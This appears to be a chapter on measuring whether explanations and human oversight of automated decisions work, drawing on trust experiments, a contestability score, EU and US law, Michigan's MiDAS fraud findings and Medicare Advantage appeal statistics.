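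### Ratings and behaviour in a fact-checking experiment

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) collected ratings and behaviour from the same 208 people, recruited online. Each participant saw eight claims, such as that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open the two documents the AI had used, and had five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. The AI was wrong about four of the claims. Its certainty was above 50% for two of the right verdicts and two of the wrong ones, so higher certainty did not make a verdict more likely to be right.

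Participants were randomly assigned to one of three groups, each of which saw a different kind of text with the verdict. One group read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the AI's level of certainty, and a control group read a sentence that only repeated the verdict and the percentage. A language model wrote the reasons, and the researchers made minor edits. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis by a member of the team, describes the same experiment in more detail.

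| | No reasons | Reasons for verdict | Reasons for certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Helpfulness of explanations (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.88 | 3.80 |
| Usefulness for each decision (1 to 7) | 4.70 | 5.12 | 4.98 |
| Decisions that people said they based on the documents | 67.8% | 71.0% | 64.8% |
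| People who opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

For the helpfulness question, participants rated whether the explanations helped them judge how reliable the AI was. Both groups that received reasons gave significantly higher ratings than the control group, but neither was measurably better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Each group saw only about 280 wrong verdicts, so the experiment could have missed a difference of several percentage points. Warren and colleagues suggest that the documents may also have made up for the lack of reasons. Still, a company that collected only the ratings would have concluded that the explanations worked.

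Participants in the control group saw no reasons, yet they rated the "explanation" 4.70 out of 7 for usefulness on average and said they had based 34% of their decisions on it. Without a similar control group, a bank that surveys its loan officers about a new explanation and gets an average of 5 can't tell whether the explanation is any better than a sentence that gives no reasons.

People's accounts of what they used also differed from what they did. The control group was far more likely to open every document, but all three groups said about equally often that they had based decisions on the documents. The reports may still be accurate, since someone who opened only one document could honestly say they used it. But a researcher who relied on the reports would have missed that explanations made people check less of the evidence.

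Across all groups, people rated the explanations as more useful when the AI was right (5.30) than when it was wrong (4.56). An organisation might therefore use low ratings of individual explanations to choose cases to recheck, at least where staff can check the evidence as these participants could.

After the task, participants also rated ten statements about the AI. Warren and colleagues call the total "trust", while Sun calls it "subjective reliance". The second name fits poorly, because several of the statements are about honesty and good intentions, and only four are about depending on the AI or acting on its information. The total had a correlation of 0.425 with how often people used the AI's verdicts, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The correlation doesn't show that trust caused people to follow the AI, because following it may have led them to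 rate it more highly. It also covers right and wrong verdicts together, and since half of the verdicts were wrong, following the AI more often was not in itself an improvement.

The 0.425 figure also conflicts with the correlations within each group, which both accounts give as −0.35, −0.17 and −0.35. The groups had similar average trust and similar average use of the AI, so combining them can't produce a correlation of 0.425. Reversing the signs wouldn't resolve the conflict, because the average would still be only about 0.3. At least one set of numbers must be wrong or must measure something else, so 0.425 is best treated as provisional until the researchers issue a correction.

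Some researchers infer attitudes from behaviour. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 12 people with dermatology expertise diagnose skin conditions and 104 other people play blackjack, with advice from an AI. They treated agreement with the AI as a sign of trust and also gave participants the System Causability Scale. Explanations that listed the features the AI had detected, such as the value of a player's cards, brought people's choices closer to the AI's without a significant gain in accuracy. Furby and colleagues concluded that some of the trust was misplaced. Researchers can detect misplaced trust from high trust ratings or agreement rates only if they also know the right answers.

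### When perceptions are the outcome

Asking people is the right way to measure the effects of a decision that are subjective experiences, such as feeling ignored or humiliated. Records of overrides or appeals cannot replace people's own accounts of these effects.

An applicant who believes that a bank's refusal is final won't appeal, even if the bank has an excellent appeals team. Asking refused applicants to rate how well they understood their options would miss those who are confident and wrong. The bank would learn more by asking them whether they can appeal, by what date and what they would need to send, then comparing their answers with its rules.

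In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) gave 267 participants a loan approval scenario and varied whether the process included explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the decision. Explanations improved participants' sense of *informational fairness* (whether the applicant receives adequate information), and the ability to contest improved their sense of *procedural fairness* (whether the process itself is fair). The study found no evidence that human oversight affected either. Both kinds of fairness contributed to how fair participants found the decision overall, which suggests that a bank should ask about reasons and appeals separately.

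These results concern perceived fairness, so they don't imply that human oversight is useless or that appeals correct mistakes. A bank could make its process seem fairer by offering an appeal that never succeeds. Participants also disagreed with any simple rule for making a process fair. More information could help them understand a decision or overwhelm them, and they wanted the bank to consider personal circumstances but still treat people consistently. Ratings alone would hide these conflicts, so a good survey includes open questions.

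The ratings also depend on whom the bank surveys. People who won an appeal will probably rate the process higher than people who lost, and neither group includes those who gave up after the letter. If the bank surveys only people who appealed, a higher success rate could raise the average rating even if the process felt no different. The bank could avoid this by surveying a random sample of everyone it refused and reporting results separately for people who won, lost or never appealed.

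### The Contestability Assessment Score

Other questionnaires are for the organisation instead of the people affected. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, propose one that rates how well an AI system allows people to challenge its decisions. An organisation awards its system points for eight properties and combines them into the Contestability Assessment Score:

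$$\text{CAS} = \sum_{p=1}^{8} \lambda_p\,\frac{s_p}{s_p^{\max}}$$

Here $s_p$ is the number of points for property $p$, $s_p^{\max}$ is the maximum, and $\lambda_p$ is its weight. The weights add up to 1, so a perfect system scores 1.

Moreira and colleagues apply the score to an AI that helps a hospital's radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI predicts whether disease is present and highlights parts of the image in a heatmap.

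| Property | What earns full marks | Weight | X-ray system | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | A model that is explainable by design | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0.150 |
| Openness to contestation | Users outside the expert group can challenge decisions | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 0.060 |
| Traceability | Detailed logs that the people concerned can see | 0.12 | 6 of 10 | 0.072 |
| Built-in safeguards | Any safeguard | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 0.120 |
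| Adaptivity | Regular updates in response to feedback | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Auditing | An independent external audit | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0.050 |
| Ease of contestation | Ten features, such as clear deadlines and free appeals | 0.07 | 2 of 10 | 0.014 |
| Explanation quality | Top ratings on the System Causability Scale | 0.07 | 25 of 50 | 0.035 |
| Total | | 1.00 | | 0.551 |

Patients at this hospital have no formal appeal, and nobody tells them of their right to contest a result. Only clinicians can challenge one. The system still scores more than half, because the two properties that directly concern challenges contribute only 0.074 of the total. If the hospital stopped clinicians from challenging the AI too, the score would fall only to 0.477.

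Safeguards contribute more to the score than both of those properties together. Moreira and colleagues describe the hospital's safeguards as minimal, but the only options are "none" and "present", so minimal safeguards get full marks. The paper also defines safeguards inconsistently, as protection from retaliation or harm during a challenge in the main text and as ways to prevent harmful decisions in the questionnaire. In another example, a bank gets full marks for safeguards even though it gives people who challenge a refusal no guarantee against retaliation.

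The score responds oddly to improvements. In one scenario, the hospital makes several easier changes, including a formal appeals process, and the total rises from 0.551 to 0.622. Most of that gain (0.050) comes from using feedback to improve the model, and the points for openness don't change.

In a more ambitious scenario the total reaches 0.927, but this includes an error. The system gets 1 of 2 points for openness, which is worth 0.060 under the formula, but the table lists 0.120. Correcting this lowers the total to 0.867. Another 0.150 of the increase comes from full marks for explainability, which the questionnaire reserves for models that are explainable by design. None of the recommendations is to replace the hospital's deep learning model with such a model. Without that 0.150, the total would be 0.717.

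### A hospital without appeals against a bank with them

In Moreira and colleagues' examples, a bank whose applicants can appeal scores lower than a hospital whose patients can't. The bank's applicants can appeal online for free, and a separate team reviews their appeals, though often slowly. The reported total for the bank is 0.44, but the contributions in the table add up to 0.513, which is still below the hospital's score. All six totals reported for the bank and a news recommender are too low. The largest gap is for an improved version of the recommender, reported as 0.60 instead of 0.872.

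That ranking depends on a single judgement about the bank's openness. The bank received 1 of 2 points, although the questionnaire awards 2 when end users can contest decisions. With 2 points it would score 0.573 and overtake the hospital. Differences of a few hundredths between systems therefore mean very little, especially if different people filled in the questionnaires.

A more basic problem is that high marks for some properties can make up for the complete absence of others. A system that was perfect except that nobody could contest its decisions would lose 0.12 for openness and 0.07 for ease, and would still score 0.81. A system with an ideal appeals process and no other merits would score 0.19. Moreira and colleagues allow other weights as long as the properties keep the same order of priority, but the first system would still score above 0.75 under any such weights.

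Their own formal definition of contestability is better in this respect because it includes the success rate of challenges for the group that succeeds least often. That rate would be zero for patients who can't appeal. The score leaves this rate out and mostly measures what Donabedian called structure, such as whether logs, audits and appeal routes exist.

Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the score relies on subjective assessments, may not suit every field, and doesn't fully address systems that make decisions extremely fast. They suggest automating some of the assessment and giving the people concerned a say in the weights. Neither change would stop an organisation from offsetting a missing appeals process with better logs.

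The questions are worth keeping. An outsider could check the answers to many of the items about ease of contestation, such as whether an appeal is free, whether there is a deadline for an answer and whether people can appeal in more than one language. A hospital that went through the list honestly would discover that its patients had no way to object, and would know what to build. Reporting only the score of 0.551 would leave out that information.

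As a checklist, the questionnaire would work best if organisations published the eight results separately and answered the questions once for each affected group. The X-ray system would then pass on openness for clinicians and fail for patients, and better logging could not offset that failure. One of the ten items about ease is whether people can see how often past challenges succeeded, which is more informative than the score itself. The hospital would have to start recording how many challenges succeed to meet this item.

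## Logs, notices and legal duties

A hospital or bank can have an appeals procedure that hardly anyone manages to use. Some of the evidence of whether the procedure works is in the organisation's logs, the letters it sent, and the dates on which staff opened and closed each case. These records are cheap to analyse, and the law requires organisations to keep some of them. But they mostly describe what staff and systems did, so an organisation can have good figures while people still suffer a great deal of harm.

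### Five measures from the files

Suppose a bank made 10,000 AI-assisted loan decisions last year. It could calculate five measures:

- The *reconstruction share* is the proportion of sampled decisions that an outsider can rebuild from the log alone. The outsider has to find the data, the model version, the output, the explanation the officer saw and the officer's decision, and get the same output by rerunning the model.
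- The *usable notice share* is the proportion of refused applicants who received a specific reason and a working way to appeal.
- *Time to escalation* runs from the first sign of a problem until the case reaches someone who can change the decision.
- *Time to resolution* runs from the applicant's challenge to the final answer, including any correction.
- *Review time* is how long an officer spends on a case before deciding.

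To measure the reconstruction share, the bank has to sample from all its decisions instead of from the log entries. If 500 of 10,000 decisions left no entry and an auditor can rebuild 90% of the others, the true share is 85.5%, but a sample drawn from the log would give 90%. Even a share of 100% would not show that the decisions were right, because an auditor can rebuild a refusal from a log that wrongly lists a paid-off debt as outstanding.

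A notice is usable only if it passes every test. If 90% of applicants get a specific reason, 90% get a working appeal route and 80% receive the letter, the share who get all three could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. The bank can find the actual share only by checking the same letters for all three. This standard is also easier to meet than the one used for the evidence rate described earlier, because a letter can give a specific reason and an appeal address without including anything that would help show that the refusal was wrong.

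Both time measures are misleading if the bank leaves out unfinished cases. Suppose 100 people appeal, 60 get an answer after 20 days, and 40 are still waiting after 120 days. The average for closed cases is 20 days, which leaves out the longest waits. A better measure is the share of appeals resolved within a fixed period, here 60% within 30 days, counted from when the applicant first complains rather than when the bank accepts the complaint. This still measures only speed, so a bank that rejected every appeal on the day it arrived would get a perfect score.

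Short review times are more informative than long ones. An officer who closes a ten-page file after five seconds can't have read it, but one who keeps it open for twenty minutes may have been doing something else. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's description of its process, but if the figure is right, the doctors can't have examined each patient's records.

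### Duties under the AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists some of these, including AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, selects job applicants or evaluates claims for public benefits. The *provider* is the company that develops the system, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. The European Commission publishes the law article by article on its AI Act Service Desk website.

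*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system. The article lists what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the inputs that produced a match, and the people who verified it. Credit scoring has no such list, so a bank's log could probably comply without recording which explanation the officer saw or why the officer disagreed with the score, and a log like that would fail the reconstruction test.

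Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions that state the expected accuracy, how the provider measured it, and what could affect it. The instructions must also describe the oversight measures, how to collect and interpret the logs and, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its outputs. They must cover specific groups "when appropriate", which could help a bank that wants to know how the model performs for self-employed applicants. Article 13 doesn't require the provider or the bank to give applicants any of this information.

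Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. The article's stated aim is an outcome, preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but it requires providers to supply only capabilities, so a system can comply even if its overseers never override it.

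*Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it poses a serious enough risk, and tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them. It must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

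The right to an explanation is in *Article 86*. It covers people who face a decision based on the output of an Annex III system (except those for critical infrastructure), if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the data protection rule discussed below, this right covers decisions in which a person made the final choice. However, people have to request the explanation, the article sets no deadline for the deployer to provide it, and they gain no right to have the decision changed.

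The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Austria's social affairs ministry takes a similar view in a manual for businesses, saying that people often need the explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court (Sozialministerium, 2025). A more sceptical article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right may have limited practical effect because it covers only certain high-risk systems and remains secondary to an equivalent right in data protection law. Article 86 partly supports this view, because it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

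### When the duties start, and for which systems

Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026. Articles 12, 13, 14 and 26 will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

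Article 86 is in a different chapter, which still applies from 2 August 2026. But the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether a refused applicant can already use the right.

A further exemption covers systems that were on the market before their starting date. The Act applies to operators of these systems only once the design changes significantly. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could avoid the new duties indefinitely. On a plain reading, its customers would also have no right under Article 86, since the exemption is from the whole Act. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

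The postponement happened mainly because technical standards were late. The Act presumes that a system that follows a harmonised European standard complies with the corresponding duty, so a standard could settle questions the Act leaves open, such as what a credit-scoring log must contain. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. The Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité lists the standards on logging, transparency and human oversight as still under development.

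The draft on logging went out for comment in May 2026 (CEN and CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Germany's standards body published the human oversight draft on 7 August, with copies priced from €105.20, and took comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). In late November the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Until the final versions appear, a bank can't rely on a harmonised standard to show that its oversight complies.

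### Contesting an automated decision under the GDPR

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers some of the same decisions, and the July 2026 amendments did not change it. Article 22 restricts decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based solely on automated processing. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The organisation must normally tell the person what it has done about a request within one month, or three if the request is complex, but it can meet that deadline by refusing the request.

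People also have a right of access to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough. If the company believed the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or court, which would weigh her right of access against the company's interest in secrecy.

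The Court also suggested that telling someone how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough. That is a counterfactual explanation, which rarely shows that a refusal was wrong. The Court linked the right of access to the right to contest a decision, but a company could follow the Court's suggestion and still send notices with an evidence rate close to zero. The right to a copy of one's own data, which is in the same article, may help someone whose record is wrong more.

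### Refusal notices in the United States

US notice rules for lenders are decades old and apply whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify a consumer of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. Lenders must keep records of consumer applications for 25 months.

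A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers refusals based on a credit report. The notice must name the agency that supplied the report and tell applicants that they have the right to get a free copy and dispute errors. The agency must usually investigate a dispute within 30 days.

For the applicant with the paid-off debt, the US rules are in some ways better than the European ones. The applicant gets the reasons automatically or after a simple request, and has a way to see the data behind them. But correcting the credit report doesn't oblige the lender to reconsider. The applicant may have to apply again, and neither US law provides a right to have a person at the bank review the refusal. A US lender could therefore give specific reasons in a high share of its notices and have no appeals process.

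### The numbers in the law

Several of these duties include a number, but it is nearly always a time limit.

| Duty | Threshold | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keep logs (AI Act) | At least six months | The log may contain wrong data |
| Verify remote biometric matches (AI Act) | Two people, with exceptions for policing and border control | Both may make the same mistake |
| Answer a request (GDPR) | One month, or three if complex | The answer may be a refusal |
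| Notify a loan applicant (US) | 30 days | The decision may be wrong |
| Keep loan records (US) | 25 months | Nobody may examine them |
| Investigate a disputed credit report (US) | Usually 30 days | The lender need not reconsider |

None of the provisions discussed here sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, a minimum review time, an expected override rate or a maximum rate of wrongful refusals. A regulator can establish from a bank's files that it deleted its logs after five months, but without such thresholds it has to use judgement to decide whether the bank's oversight is ineffective.

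### Telling review from a rubber stamp

Whether human involvement is meaningful matters most under Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies only to decisions based *solely* on automated processing. The EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2018 that require human review to be more than a token, so a bank can't avoid the rule by having an employee just click "confirm". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts a version of this test into law by treating a decision as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement.

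Courts consider what reviewers did as well as their job descriptions. In 2023 a court of appeal in Amsterdam considered Uber's deactivation of drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that it had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic. In the same year the EU Court of Justice ruled against the credit agency SCHUFA, which had argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If a lender's staff rarely override a score, that can therefore help establish that the law on automated decisions applies, but it doesn't show whether the scores were wrong.

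IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says an organisation that claims real oversight needs more than an organisational chart to support the claim. It should be able to produce records showing the reviewer's name, what the reviewer had the authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, where the reviewer can escalate a case, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. A regulator could add review times and the data shown on the reviewer's screen to this list.

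Evidence of what a reviewer saw and was allowed to do is useful for exposing fake review. If the reviewer saw only the score, or would have needed a manager's permission to depart from it, the review was not meaningful. The same evidence is much weaker proof that review works. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians had the patient's details and were competent to reject the biased model's advice, but their accuracy still fell. A bank would need to plant errors or re-review a random sample of cases to find out how many wrong decisions its reviewers catch, and the official tests don't require either.

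### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud in benefit claims. MiDAS followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, so nobody needed explainable AI to find out how it worked. The harm came from the rules and the procedure around them.

Court rulings in two later lawsuits, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* and *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, describe how MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with employers' records. One of its rules spread a person's earnings evenly over a calendar quarter. If someone earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost the job, and truthfully claimed benefits for the remaining eight weeks, the rule would assign them $500 for each of the 13 weeks. They would then appear to have worked while claiming benefits.

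MiDAS then sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire about whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. It did not include the facts behind the suspicion. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking because their benefits had ended, sometimes years before. Claimants had ten days to answer, and the system treated those who didn't as having committed fraud. They then received a notice that their actions indicated an intention to mislead, again without the underlying facts, and had 30 days to appeal.

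People who missed the notice also lost the chance to appeal, and many first heard of the finding when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest.

The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015, after claimants and a trade union had sued. It then reviewed the old cases. In the first batch of 22,427 automated findings, 93% were wrong. By August 2017 it had reviewed 62,784 cases:

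| How the finding was made | Cases | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

That is about 44,000 unsupported accusations of fraud. Some of the people whose accusations were reversed may still have owed money because they were overpaid through an honest mistake. Decisions with human involvement were wrong less often, but still almost half the time. Staff may have caught some errors, or they may have handled different kinds of case.

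Some measures would have looked excellent throughout. Because MiDAS followed fixed rules, an auditor with the inputs could have rebuilt nearly any finding. The system worked quickly, and people who never opened a notice did not appeal, which kept the number of appeals down. Four other checks would have raised the alarm within months:

- **Notices opened.** The agency could have counted how many claimants logged in during the ten days. An unopened questionnaire is evidence that the message failed to arrive, and the system treated it as evidence of fraud.
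- **Usable notices.** Anyone who read a handful of the notices would have seen that they gave no facts to dispute.
- **Review time.** For findings by MiDAS alone it was zero, despite the seriousness of the accusation.
- **A random re-review.** If 85% of findings were wrong, a check of just 20 would have turned up about 17 errors, with practically no chance of fewer than ten.

The re-review is the only one of the four that measures wrong decisions directly, and it would have taken a few days of staff time. It also depends on old records. The agency finished its review almost four years after the first findings. If it had kept its logs for only six months, the AI Act's minimum, it could not have reconstructed most of the findings.

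### Gaming the measures

When managers set a target for a measure, staff can often meet it without achieving what the measure was supposed to represent. A loan officer who has to override at least 5% of recommendations can pick small loans at random near the end of the month, and random overrides catch almost no errors. A target for following recommendations can be worse. In 2023 the medical news site STAT reported that managers at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length that an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth said that it used the tool as a guide and not to decide coverage, but under a target like that, staff who exercise their judgement risk their jobs.

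England set a four-hour limit for treatment in hospital emergency departments. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye estimated in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* that the limit cut affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and their mortality by about 14%, even though staff responded partly by admitting more patients just before the four hours ran out, which looks like gaming. A limit on how long appeals take might help in the same way if waiting is a large part of the harm, as it is for someone without an income. It would help less if the main problem is that the reviewer gets the answer wrong, and it could cause more errors by rushing the reviewer.

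Gaming an explanation is harder to detect, because a letter can be accurate and specific and still leave out the one reason the applicant could dispute. A bank could also test several versions of its letter and keep the one that leads to the fewest appeals, and every version might count as a usable notice. An auditor can look for this by taking a random sample of refusals, working out all the reasons for each, and checking whether the reasons the bank left out were easier to dispute than the ones it gave.

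Organisations can also use oversight and explanations to pass responsibility to someone with less power to prevent the harm. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The AI Act allows a provider to leave some oversight measures to the deployer. A lender, for example, might assign them to a loan officer who has 200 cases a day and whose name is on each decision. An applicant who is refused then gets a letter with an appeal address and has to find any mistake themselves. The provider and lender can meet and log every duty to inform without anyone checking whether the refusal was right.

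Pairing measures makes this more difficult. A bank could report time to resolution next to the share of rejected appeals that an independent reviewer would have upheld, and override rates next to the share of overrides that were warranted. It could also track what happened to people once it knew that it had wronged them:

$$\text{redress share} = \frac{\text{people restored to the position they would have been in}}{\text{people found to have been wronged}}$$

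The denominator should include people who never complained. When one appeal reveals a faulty rule, the bank should search its files for everyone else the rule affected. A refund alone may not be enough to count in the numerator, since a person whose wages the state took may also have missed rent or gone bankrupt. Michigan did not agree until 2022 to pay $20 million to settle the claims of people who had lost money to false findings of fraud.

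## Appeal records: how often challenged decisions are reversed

The *reversal rate* is the share of challenged decisions that an organisation changes after review. It measures error only indirectly, because it leaves out decisions that nobody challenged, and because reviewers can uphold wrong decisions or reverse reasonable ones. Records from US health insurers and from social media platforms in the EU show how much these limitations matter.

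### Denied care in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. More than half of its members are in Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers a fixed amount per person. These insurers require patients to get approval, called *prior authorization*, before receiving some services, such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. Because the payment is fixed, an insurer can keep more of it by approving less care.

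Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%) in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials (about 470,000), and 80.7% of those appeals (about 380,000) succeeded at least partly.

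These figures don't mean that 80.7% of denials were wrong, because nobody reviewed the other 88.5%. Suppose every reversal marks a wrong denial and every failed appeal a right one. If $a$ is the share of denials that people appeal and $r$ is the reversal rate, the share of all denials that are wrong, $w$, must satisfy

$$a\,r \;\le\; w \;\le\; 1 - a(1-r)$$

With $a = 0.115$ and $r = 0.807$, the true share could be anywhere from 9% to 98%. The table shows four situations that would produce the same appeal record, in which people appeal 115 of 1,000 denials and win 93 of those appeals.

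| Wrong denials per 1,000 | Wrongly denied who appeal | Rightly denied who appeal | Wrong denials never corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | 100% | 2.4% | 0 |
| 130 | 72% | 2.5% | 37 |
| 807 | 11.5% | 11.4% | 714 |
| 978 | 9.5% | 100% | 885 |

Only the first and last rows are far-fetched. In the second row, people mostly know when they have a good case. In the third, whether someone appeals has nothing to do with the merits of their case. The third row has about twenty times as many wrong denials left standing as the second, but no analysis of the appeal totals could distinguish the two rows.

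### Auditing denials that nobody appealed

The remedy is to draw a random sample of unchallenged denials and have independent reviewers decide them again. Suppose reviewers examine 400 and find that 48 are wrong. That is 12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 15%. Adding the reversals gives an estimate for all denials:

$$0.093 + 0.885 \times 0.12 \approx 0.20$$

About a fifth of denials would then be wrong, with a range of 17% to 23% instead of 9% to 98%. The audit would also show how well appeals work. About 435,000 wrong denials a year would go unchallenged, and appeals would correct 47% of all wrong denials. The margin of error depends on the number of files reviewed and barely on the number of denials, so a review of 400 files is about as precise for 3.6 million denials as for 36,000.

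Reviewers' own mistakes can distort the result. If they catch every wrong denial but also judge 5% of the correct denials to be wrong, they would report that 12% of denials were wrong when the true figure is about 7%. So an audit needs a fixed standard and more than one opinion on doubtful files.

The HHS Office of Inspector General, the US health department's watchdog, carried out a similar audit for *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Reviewers examined a random sample of 247 denials that 15 large insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, drawn from all denials, whether or not they had been appealed. Coding experts compared each request with Medicare's coverage rules. If the question was whether the patient needed the care, a physician read the medical records, and the request counted as medically necessary only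 if a panel of three physicians agreed.

An estimated 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). In the same year, more than 80% of appeals succeeded. Applying the appeal success rate to all denials would have overestimated the share of wrong denials by a factor of about six.

The appeals system left about four fifths of the wrong denials in place after three months. Only 2.8% of denials were both wrong under the rules and reversed in that time. In the sample, insurers had reversed every wrong denial that somebody appealed. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the main problem was that people didn't appeal, not how insurers handled the appeals they received.

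The audit also casts doubt on the assumption that every reversed denial was wrong. According to KFF, people appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019, so at least 6% of all denials were reversed. That is about twice the 2.8% that auditors would have called wrong, though the comparison is rough because the two figures cover different insurers and periods, and the 2.8% could be as high as 5.7%. Some doctors probably won their appeals by sending a document that was missing the first time. If so, even 9%, the share of denials that the 2024 reversals seem to prove wrong, is too high.

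One of the wrong denials concerned a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome who needed a walker costing about $112. The insurer refused because its own criteria allowed one such device every five years, and the patient had received a cane within that time. Medicare's rules had no such limit. A letter giving this reason would have been specific and faithful to the decision, but it would have helped only a patient who knew that the insurer's rule was stricter than Medicare's. In other cases, insurers asked for records they already had.

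The true share may be higher than 13.3%, because the panel normally gave a second opinion only when the first physician thought the care was necessary. This guarded against wrongly criticising an insurer but let through mistakes in the insurer's favour. However, the Inspector General could not tell whether the regulator would consider all of these denials improper, because the regulator's guidance on insurers' own criteria was vague. New rules on those criteria have applied since 2024, so the 2019 result can't simply stand in for the missing 2024 data.

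### The Inspector General's 2026 reports

The Inspector General published two reports in June 2026 on care after a hospital stay. They compare denial and reversal rates at 19 insurers in June 2024, so they can't replace the earlier review of individual files. The table shows these rates, as summarised in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), and the range that the formula above gives for each type of care.

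| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Possible share of denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* treats the 95% reversal rate as a sign that insurers initially denied some patients necessary care, and as a reason to worry about the denials nobody appealed. Both points are fair, but the reversal rates don't show that nursing facility denials are the least accurate of the three, because the possible ranges overlap almost completely.

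The ranking is the opposite when reversals are counted per request instead of per appeal. Insurers issued and later reversed denials for about 2 of every 100 requests for nursing facilities and about 8 of every 100 requests for long-term care hospitals.

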